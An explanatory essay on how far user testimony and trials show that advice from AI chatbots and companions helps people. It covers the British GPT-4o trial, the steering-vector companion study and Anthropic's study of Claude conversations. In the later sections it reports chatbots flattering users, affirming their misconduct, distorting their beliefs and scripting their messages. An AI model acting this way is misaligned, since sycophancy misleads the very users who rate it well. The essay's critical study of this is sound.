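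The evidence an advertiser needs depends on what it claims. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a reprint of FTC advice for small businesses, says that a company may state that two out of three doctors recommend its pain reliever if a reliable survey found this. By the same reasoning, a good survey of clients could support an advertisement saying that 90% of them are satisfied, but a claim that the advice had made them richer would need evidence about their finances.

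## Personal advice from a chatbot: a British trial with a comparison conversation

Like clients of financial advisers, people who take personal advice from AI chatbots mostly speak well of it. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked an AI system for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 92.7% of those had found it somewhat or very helpful. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar survey from November 2025. By then 19.2% had asked for such advice, and 91.7% of them called it helpful, though only 25% called it very helpful.

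These surveys partly avoid the problem of hearing only from satisfied users who stayed, because they included anyone who had ever tried a chatbot for this purpose. In the second survey, 57% of those people hardly ever used one this way. But a free, instant service can easily earn a rating of "somewhat helpful". McBain and colleagues also warn that the ratings may reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, rather than good advice.

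Heavier users of AI have a higher opinion of it. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50. Overall, respondents viewed human mental health professionals more favourably than AI tools, but the 99 heaviest AI users rated the two almost equally. Using AI may have raised their opinion of it, or they may have used it heavily because they already liked it.

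Users also report harm when asked about it. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey by Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, in which 23% of AI users said wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. This is compatible with 92% calling the advice helpful, because someone who often consults a chatbot may get both good and bad advice.

The advice that users praise probably has some merit. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people who give advice at work, such as teachers and counsellors, ranked AI advice above the most popular answers on Reddit, without knowing which was which. But the quality of the advice doesn't show whether it benefited anyone.

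### One group discussed problems, the other hobbies

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested what happens after people get personal advice from a chatbot. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose one topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the most popular.

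In eight of the versions, participants discussed a personal problem, and GPT-4o's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, or included what the participant had already revealed about themselves. In the ninth, participants discussed a hobby or interest. Everyone filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last set, and there was no sign that any group lost more people than the others, so the results still included participants the advice hadn't helped.

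The hobby group spent the same amount of time with the same chatbot, GPT-4o, which also gave them advice, though less often. Comparing the groups therefore shows what people gain from discussing a personal problem rather than something pleasant with a chatbot. It can't show what they gain from using a chatbot at all, because everyone in the trial used one.

| Result after two to three weeks | Personal problem | Hobby or interest |
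|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice than non-followers did (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' well-being had improved than non-followers' | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The trial measured well-being with a single score that combined ten questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, after adjusting for starting scores. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. One point on such a score is usually about one standard deviation, so the trial probably rules out more than a tiny lasting advantage from discussing a problem.

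An average can hide people who got much worse. In each version of the conversation, about 6% to 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety. The rate was much the same whether people had discussed problems or hobbies. Without the hobby group, someone might have blamed the chatbot's advice for the decline, so complaints about an advisor need a comparison group as much as praise does.

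Giving GPT-4o personal information slightly raised the share of people who followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05. But even these participants did no better than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal information probably made up for the discomfort of discussing a problem, rather than making people better off than a chat about hobbies would have.

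The questionnaires measured feelings and symptoms, not whether participants achieved their aims. They would have missed the benefit to someone who followed advice to apply for a better job and was on her way to getting it three weeks later, but felt no happier.

### "I followed it and felt better"

At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Among people who had discussed a problem, those who had followed the advice gave ratings a point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was almost exactly the same among people who had discussed a hobby, so it is not good evidence that the advice about problems worked.

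The wording of the question may have created part of the gap, since someone who followed no advice can hardly say that following it made her feel better. But both groups answered the same question, so the wording doesn't explain why the gap was just as large in the hobby group.

Followers had some reason to say they felt better, since their well-being had improved more than non-followers' on questionnaires that did not ask about the advice. The same was true in the hobby group, where the difference was if anything larger. A participant who said "I followed it and felt better" could have been right on both counts, but she couldn't have known from her own experience whether she would have felt just as good after a conversation about hobbies.

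Followers in both groups may have felt better because acting on almost any sensible suggestion does people good. Or people who were already prepared to change something may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Some participants may also have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the researchers chose at random who had which conversation, but not who followed the advice.

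Nor does the trial show that following advice is useless. Suppose that following it really does raise well-being by 0.11. Discussing a problem increased the share of followers by 16 percentage points, so it would have raised the group's average well-being by only

0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

This is too small for the trial to detect. It is safer to conclude that a good report from someone who followed advice on her problem is no evidence that the advice helped her more than a chat about a hobby would have.

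Participants' ratings were more informative when the researchers compared the two groups. On average, people who had discussed problems and people who had discussed hobbies gave the advice similar ratings and had similar lasting well-being. A listener who heard only from people who had discussed a problem, as is normal with testimonials, would be misled.

Yamashita (2026), in the Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS, reports that the researchers have since expanded the trial to 6,474 British adults and two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. Discussing a problem again gave no lasting advantage in well-being, and people who followed advice about hobbies again improved too. According to studio pahoo (2026), a private Japanese website that summarises the new version,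 the finding on well-being held for all three models. The result therefore doesn't seem specific to GPT-4o, though newer models might do better.

### Five days of advice about relationships

Long-term users may rate a chatbot more highly partly because they have got used to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed users for five days. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes chatbots. Their results cover 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on set topics such as how to repair a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that had no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a survey they had filled in.

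Users' ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point between the first day and the fifth. The rise per session was small, about 0.12 standard deviations, and the researchers left stable differences between people out of that calculation, which makes the effect look larger. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and of how close users felt to it rose at a similar pace. Personalisation did not detectably change any of these trends.

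The chatbot that had no information about its users also kept no record from one day to the next, so it couldn't have adapted to anyone. People still found it more useful each day, though they did not find its responses any more appropriate.

Some of the rise may reflect real benefit. Users may have learned to ask better questions, or the later topics may have suited the chatbot better. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's relationships improved. They attribute the rise to repeated exposure, but every group had five sessions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of anything else that changed over the five days. They also excluded the people who started but did not complete all five sessions, about one in ten, some of whom may have left because they were unimpressed.

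By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, they were also less comfortable asking people than at the start, the exception being the group whose chatbot received the survey summary. Nobody in the study went without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline. If it did, regular users may come to prefer a chatbot partly because asking a person has become harder, not because its advice is better.

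### A well-being app tested against a waiting list

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, did find benefits from a chatbot. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to six weeks' access to an app called Flourish or to a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks to students about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, taking a walk in nature or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked students to use it at least two days a week.

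After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with the app would have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the app had no effect. Students with the app also gained more in resilience and sense of belonging, and their loneliness fell further. They showed no detectable improvement in negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

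Most of these gains only just passed the usual statistical test. For each one, chance alone would produce a result that large between 2% and 5% of the time, and the researchers tested more than a dozen measures. But they had registered their hypotheses in advance, and most of the results point the same way, so a small benefit is a more likely explanation than chance.

This doesn't contradict the British trial, because the comparison groups were different. If any friendly conversation with a chatbot makes people feel slightly better, a trial with a waiting list can detect that effect, but a trial that compares two conversations can't, because both groups get the same benefit. The students also used the app for weeks, and it gave them things to do as well as conversation.

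Using a waiting list as the comparison has a weakness of its own, because students knew whether they had the app, and those who did may have expected to feel better, like the people who used mislabelled self-help tapes. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may have come from taking part or feeling supported, rather than from anything specific to the app.

The researchers also asked students what using the app had been like, and 58% described improvements in overall well-being without being prompted. The researchers treat this testimony as support for the measured gains. But loneliness fell in both groups over the term, so many students on the waiting list could have truthfully reported an improvement too. The researchers could have found out how many by asking those students a similar question about how the term had gone.

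### The Ash study, which had no comparison group

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. They rated their lives when they started and four weeks later. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home slightly more often. The gains ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations.

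These are changes over time, not estimates of benefit, and regression to the mean could explain all of the gain in life satisfaction. The correlation between users' first and later scores was about 0.53. Suppose they came at a low point from a population whose average was 6.0, well below the international average of 6.7 that the researchers cite. With no help from Ash, their expected score four weeks later would be

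6.0 + 0.53 × (4.96 − 6.0) ≈ 5.45

This is almost exactly what they reported. The calculation shows that we would see much the same improvement even if Ash had failed to help. It doesn't show that Ash did fail, because nobody knows whether 6.0 is the right average for people who might download such an app.

The study also included only people who answered the second questionnaire. They had used Ash on an average of 17.7 of the first 28 days, compared with 12.4 days in a random sample of other users. That sample left out anyone who had stopped before the fourth week, so the gap in use between the people in the study and everyone who tried the app was probably larger.

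Users who were active on more days improved slightly more. The researchers suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may help them. But people who find they are improving may also return more often, as patients in the alcohol trial Project MATCH seem to have done.

Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes Ash, the lead author received a stipend from it, and the fourth disclosed funding or payment from it. Van Swearingen and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that their results may reflect regression to the mean or natural recovery, and that their sample over-represents engaged users. The Flourish trial was no more independent, since two of its authors work for the app's maker and another holds shares in it. It is better evidence because it had a randomly chosen comparison group.

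### How far the results apply to long-term users

None of these studies followed people who had relied on a chatbot for years. Participants in the British trial had a single conversation, and they had it because researchers paid them. A good or bad answer may matter more to someone who turns to a chatbot with an urgent question. The researchers also screened out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial provides little evidence about how safe ordinary chatbots are.

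Long-term use could make the advice better, because a chatbot with a record of hundreds of conversations has far more information about the user than GPT-4o had in the trial. Luettgau and colleagues expect that such detailed personal information could also make people even more likely to follow the advice, which would help them only if the advice was good. Participants in the trial showed little sign of being more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% said they had followed the advice even when it concerned something consequential or hard to undo.

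Trials of AI companions come somewhat closer to long-term use, though they have lasted only about four weeks.

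## AI companions: attachment, praise and measured well-being

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not their makers intended this. Some users talk to one every day for months, and a few say it saved their lives.

### Users who say a chatbot saved them

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika, a popular companion app, for more than a month. Thirty of them wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that on at least one occasion it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

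This is more credible than a general statement that a chatbot has improved someone's life. The student knew what she was thinking of doing, and if the conversation came just before she changed her mind, it was a noticeable and plausible cause. But she couldn't know what she would have done if the app had been down that night. She might have called a friend, or the impulse might have passed. At the time of the survey, in late 2021, Replika also referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, so a crisis line may also have helped her.

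Maples and colleagues emailed people picked at random from a list of Replika users and paid $20 for each completed survey. They did not hear from anyone who had given up on the app within a month, and a student who had died by suicide while using it could not have replied. They warn about selection bias. Of the students who replied, 37% described none of the benefits the researchers counted. Replika probably helped some people through a crisis, but the survey can't show whether it prevented more suicides than it contributed to.

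Users of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the British trial, gave similar testimony when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that month with the hashtag #keep4o on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One user wrote that the model "saved me from anxiety and depression", and another wrote, "I lost my digital friend".

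The posts came from only 381 accounts. People who preferred GPT-5, or who hadn't noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai also points out that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. In a 2026 analysis of a much larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* classed only 15% as being about users' experiences with GPT-4o. In many of the others, users organised the campaign, discussed users' rights or criticised OpenAI, so the size of the protest is a poor guide to how many people believed the model had helped them.

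OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which means getting pleasure from it, and wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out or carry on with it. People usually want what they like, but after repeated exposure the two can diverge. A heavy smoker may enjoy each cigarette less than he did at 18 and still find it harder to go without one.

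Satisfaction ratings mostly measure how much users like an advisor, and grief at losing it mostly measures how much they want it, but neither measures whether it benefits them. If people can want something more while liking it less and gaining nothing from it, long-term users could become steadily more attached to an advisor that doesn't help them.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

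*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI. The researchers asked a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% took part until the end.

The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was in five steps, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more personal and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Participants could not undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently, which often works when a chatbot has only been given written instructions.

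The experiment randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot and a topic to discuss, either personal matters or British politics. It also randomized whether the chatbot had any record of their earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings are out of 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
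|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points higher, easily chance | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
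| Emotional health at the end | 0.00 SD | |
| Social health at the end | 0.04 SD higher, could be chance | |

The warmer chatbots lost much of their appeal while people grew sadder about parting from them. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to that. The trial doesn't show that attachment would have kept growing for months.

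Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen. They found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and treated this as a possible sign of dependence. The figure is less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two had been unrelated, the share with both would have been

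0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. For most people, liking and wanting moved in the same direction. The random assignment provides better evidence of an effect. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. If the versions made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40.

The warmer versions lifted people's mood slightly more in the minutes after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the month. By the end, they made no measurable difference to emotional health, a score based on questions about depression, anxiety and general well-being. The margin of error ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a tiny effect.

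That result compares one kind of chatbot with another. To measure the effect of a month of conversations, Kirk and colleagues used a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single session and answered questions again a month later. People who discussed personal matters for the month had about the same emotional health afterward as this group, while those who discussed politics did slightly better, by 0.09 SD. This comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to them. Within the four-week trial, which did assign topics randomly, personal conversations left people 0.06 SD worse off than political ones.

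Participants' helpfulness ratings fit these results surprisingly well. People rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and their well-being was equal too. They rated personal conversations less helpful than political ones, by about four points, and the people who had personal conversations ended up in slightly worse emotional health. Two matches could be a coincidence, and a political discussion may seem helpful because it contains more facts. Still, answers to "Was it helpful?" apparently matched well-being better than answers to "Will you miss it?". As in the trial that compared problems with hobbies, though, the ratings were informative only because there were several groups to compare.

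### Does it matter whether people choose the chatbot?

This trial assigned participants their chatbots, whereas people who use a companion for years have repeatedly chosen to keep using it. Seligman thought that choosing a therapy might itself help people recover. If something similar is true of companions, trials that assign them will underestimate how much they benefit people who choose them.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. Each participant recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. About two thirds preferred the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one or the other, regardless of preference, and had them exchange text messages for five minutes. The analysis covers 944 people.

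Among people who had asked for the chatbot, those who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied than those who got a person. They also enjoyed the conversation more and felt more empathy from their partner. Among those who had asked for a person, the chatbot scored only half a point higher on satisfaction and no higher on the other measures. The researchers used another AI model to rate the empathy of the chatbot's messages, and the ratings were no higher when people had asked for the chatbot. People who wanted support from a chatbot seem to have valued the same quality of support more.

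This could mean that people who choose a chatbot differ from those who don't, or that people simply enjoy getting their choice. People who asked for a human stranger and got one were no happier than people who got one against their wishes, which suggests that the difference lies in the people. But this doesn't settle the matter, because those who had asked for a stranger were disappointed, saying they received less emotional support than they had expected. Everyone in these experiments also stated a preference first. A better test would let some people choose and give others the same partner without asking them.

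The assignment also wasn't perfectly random. The software switched people to the chatbot if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes, and more of the human conversations broke down. Shi and colleagues say that including the excluded conversations made little difference. More importantly, they asked people about the conversation straight afterwards and didn't test whether it improved their lives. So people who choose AI support probably enjoy it more than people assigned to it would, but we don't yet know whether they benefit more.

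The conversations changed whom people would choose to talk to next. Of those assigned to the chatbot, 70% said they would choose a chatbot over a stranger in future, compared with 46% of those assigned to a person. Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day study with OpenAI to examine whether preferences also shift over a longer period. The 981 participants all used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned what to talk about. Before and after the study, they answered separately whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

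| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | 32% | 43% | 83% | 72% |
| Anything they liked | 25% | 34% | 81% | 75% |
| Non-personal matters | 20% | 19% | 83% | 82% |

At the start, 32% of one group and 20% of another were willing to choose AI, a bigger gap than chance would normally produce. Exclusions may have caused some of this gap, since the analysis includes fewer than 40% of the people who enrolled. After the researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences, the personal group still shifted much further towards AI than the non-personal group.

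The shift might be a sensible response to evidence, since after the five-minute chats people rated the chatbot as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Habit could produce the same change. A user who now prefers to confide in ChatGPT may be right to do so, but her preference is partly a result of having used it, and would probably have shifted the same way if she had been assigned to use it against her wishes.

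### Less lonely for an hour, or less lonely?

Many users say that a companion makes them less lonely, and some experiments support them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by the marketing scholar Julian De Freitas and co-authors, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The researchers' own account in To Vima, *Can AI make us less lonely?*, describes another experiment in which about 1,100 people rated their loneliness daily for a week, some of them while using a companion. Erik Hermann, another marketing scholar, told Schoenberger that the work was the first rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

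The team's study of app reviews is less convincing. Companion apps had higher ratings when more of their reviews mentioned loneliness, and the researchers inferred that people who used the apps to feel less lonely got more out of them. But a lonely person whom the app didn't help may have deleted it without writing a review.

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting relief. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. According to PsyPost, students' bad moods eased immediately after they talked to the chatbot, but they didn't gain a greater sense of belonging over time.

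*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike still said it had affected their relationships more. They may have been right, or they may have assumed that something so humanlike must have had an effect.

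*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the largest experiment, a four-week study of more than 12,000 French adults by CESifo, a Munich-based research network. The study suggests that people can feel better about a conversation with a chatbot and still end up lonelier.

These findings are compatible because a companion can relieve loneliness for a while without reducing it in the long run, much as a painkiller relieves a headache without making headaches rarer. A user who says "I feel less lonely when I talk to it" is probably right, and that relief is worth having for someone alone at two in the morning. The trials give little support to the further claim that "I am a less lonely person because of it". But most of their participants had a companion because researchers gave them one, and someone who has no one else to talk to may benefit more than they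 did.

### Lonely people look for companions

Studies of people who chose a companion for themselves avoid that problem but are subject to selection bias. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. About half had used it for more than a year, so this is one of the few studies with many long-term users. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

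People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used them for other reasons, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. Yet when the researchers asked users how the chatbots had affected them, many mentioned emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, although some also mentioned dependence and withdrawing from other people.

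The users who reported benefits may have been right. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and such people tend to have lower well-being anyway. Similarly, hospital patients are in worse health than other people, even when the hospital is good. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may lead people to use companions, rather than companions lowering their well-being.

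Following people over time should help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. They report that sustained use predicts lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spend less time with people in person. The evidence for this is thin. How much people used chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers allowed for their well-being at the start and their later use. The link ran through later use, and the researchers estimated it by multiplying two associations:

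(earlier use with later use) × (later use with later well-being)

For intensity of use, the product was −0.03. Someone whose use was one SD more intense at the start would be expected to score 0.03 SD lower a year later by this route, a difference too small to notice. The second association also compares two things measured in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had become unhappy during the year. The same applies to time spent with other people.

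Only 439 of the original users, or 37%, completed the second survey. Most of the others had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Happier people and heavier users were less likely to return, so the study probably lost many of the contented heavy users who would have given the most favorable testimony. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but it can't recover what those people would have said.

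*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found signs of both processes. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did tended to become lonelier. If both processes are real, a user could be lonelier after a year partly because of the companion, even though she felt better every time she opened the app. She would then have good reason to say it helped her.

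### What distress at losing a companion shows

The people who mourned GPT-4o gave good evidence that they were attached to it and that losing it hurt. The hurt matters whether or not the model had been helping them, and it is a reason for a company to give users notice and time to adjust.

Users' grief at losing a model is weak evidence that it had improved their lives. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warmer manner made people sadder to part from the chatbot without making them any healthier or less lonely. A company could therefore increase its users' eventual grief without doing them any more good. Grief is not evidence that a companion was useless either, because people can be miserable after losing something that was good for them, such as a close friend who moves abroad, or something that was not, such as cigarettes.

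A woman who feels terrible in the week after her companion disappears learns only what losing it is like. Because the distress comes right after the loss, it is especially easy to misread, and she may conclude that she couldn't have coped without the companion. She can't learn from that week, or from the relief she would feel if the company brought it back, whether she would have spent more evenings with other people if she had never had it.

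## Ratings of AI assistants by users who may have been misled

Unlike a user who loses a companion, a user misled by a chatbot may not notice that anything is wrong. If a chatbot convinces a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, he may well be grateful for the warning and give the chatbot a good rating.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how users rate conversations of this kind. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The study covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and more than 500,000 from the previous year or so that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

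### What the researchers looked for

Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion or by presenting a guess about someone else's feelings as fact. A user might let Claude make value judgments for her, such as whether she is a good person or whether her boyfriend is "toxic". Or Claude might script her actions, for example by writing a message that she sends word for word to an ex-partner.

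Sharma and colleagues distinguished the potential for harm from signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying she regretted sending a message. They did so because a message scripted by an AI can still say exactly what the sender means. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade the potential for harm in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

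According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential was rare, but mild potential for each type of harm appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 48 of every 100,000 conversations, and signs of a scripted action that went against the user's values appeared in 18. Both rates are probably underestimates, because people who follow a chatbot's advice don't always tell it what happened.

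Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the rated conversations. The table compares this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential and of those with signs of actual harm.

| Type of harm | Severe potential | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where there were signs of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
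| Delegated value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Well below |
| Scripted actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Well below |

This suggests that users can report a harm when it has visible effects. A woman who sends her sister a message that Claude wrote may find out the same evening that it was a mistake. Users don't notice a false belief in the same way, because it seems true to them. If Claude has persuaded her that a friend is spying on her, she may end the friendship and be glad she did.

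### How much the ratings show

The contrast between beliefs and actions arises partly from how the researchers detected harm. They relied largely on expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", to identify scripted actions that had gone wrong, and on statements such as "you've opened my eyes" to identify false beliefs. A user is unlikely to give Claude a thumbs-up just after telling it she regrets taking its advice, or a thumbs-down just after thanking it. The researchers would have missed a user who damaged a friendship with a scripted message and never realised why.

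The finding on delegated value judgments is the weakest. The researchers found no signs of actual harm of this type in the 1.5 million conversations and had no confirmed example to test their classifier on.

The ratings of conversations with potential for harm have a milder version of the same problem. When the classifier graded distorted beliefs, a user's objections counted toward a lower grade. Conversations in which users argued with Claude were therefore less likely to be classed as potentially harmful, and those users were probably less pleased with Claude.

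Timing may also explain part of the gap. Users gave a thumbs-up to 76% of rated conversations in October 2024 and 84% a year later, and conversations with potential for harm became more common over the same period. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate nearly a percentage point above the baseline. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics.

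The classifier also made mistakes. In a test on 50 conversations, it gave the same grade as a human 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. That test was too small to show how well it detects severe cases of distorted belief, which it found in one of every 1,300 conversations. If it wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, nearly two thirds of those cases would be false alarms.

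Users also rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something earlier in the chat, such as a good recipe. Those who gave ratings were probably more pleased or more annoyed than most. Because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they couldn't find out how users' lives went afterwards.

Even with these limits, the data give little reason to treat approval as a sign that a user has not been misled. Suppose that 5% of rated conversations had moderate or severe potential for harm, and that 85% of those received a thumbs-up. The share with such potential among the conversations that users liked would be

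0.05 × 0.85 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%. Learning that the user approved would hardly change a listener's estimate, and would move it slightly in the wrong direction.

### Why people prefer an assistant that takes their side

According to Sharma and colleagues, Claude distorted beliefs most often through sycophancy, by agreeing with what users already thought. Experiments can test whether agreement itself earns praise. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people who give advice, and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, describes someone who left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin.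 A popular reply on Reddit said the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to a version that tended to affirm what users had done or to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming version were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that they rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

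Nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts, since the researchers heard only one side. But random assignment should have made the two groups about equally blameworthy on average. If one group was much surer of being right, at least one group must have misjudged its own conduct. The ratings couldn't show which, because people would probably have preferred the affirming chatbot either way.

In other experiments, Cheng and colleagues used written scenarios about someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person, and those who read an affirming answer also felt more justified than those who read an answer that agreed with Reddit. Some of this difference may have arisen because the criticism made the second group less sure of themselves.

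Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, avoided this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral chatbot did. This result suggests that the choice of comparison matters, though the experiment's measures differed somewhat from those Cheng and colleagues used.

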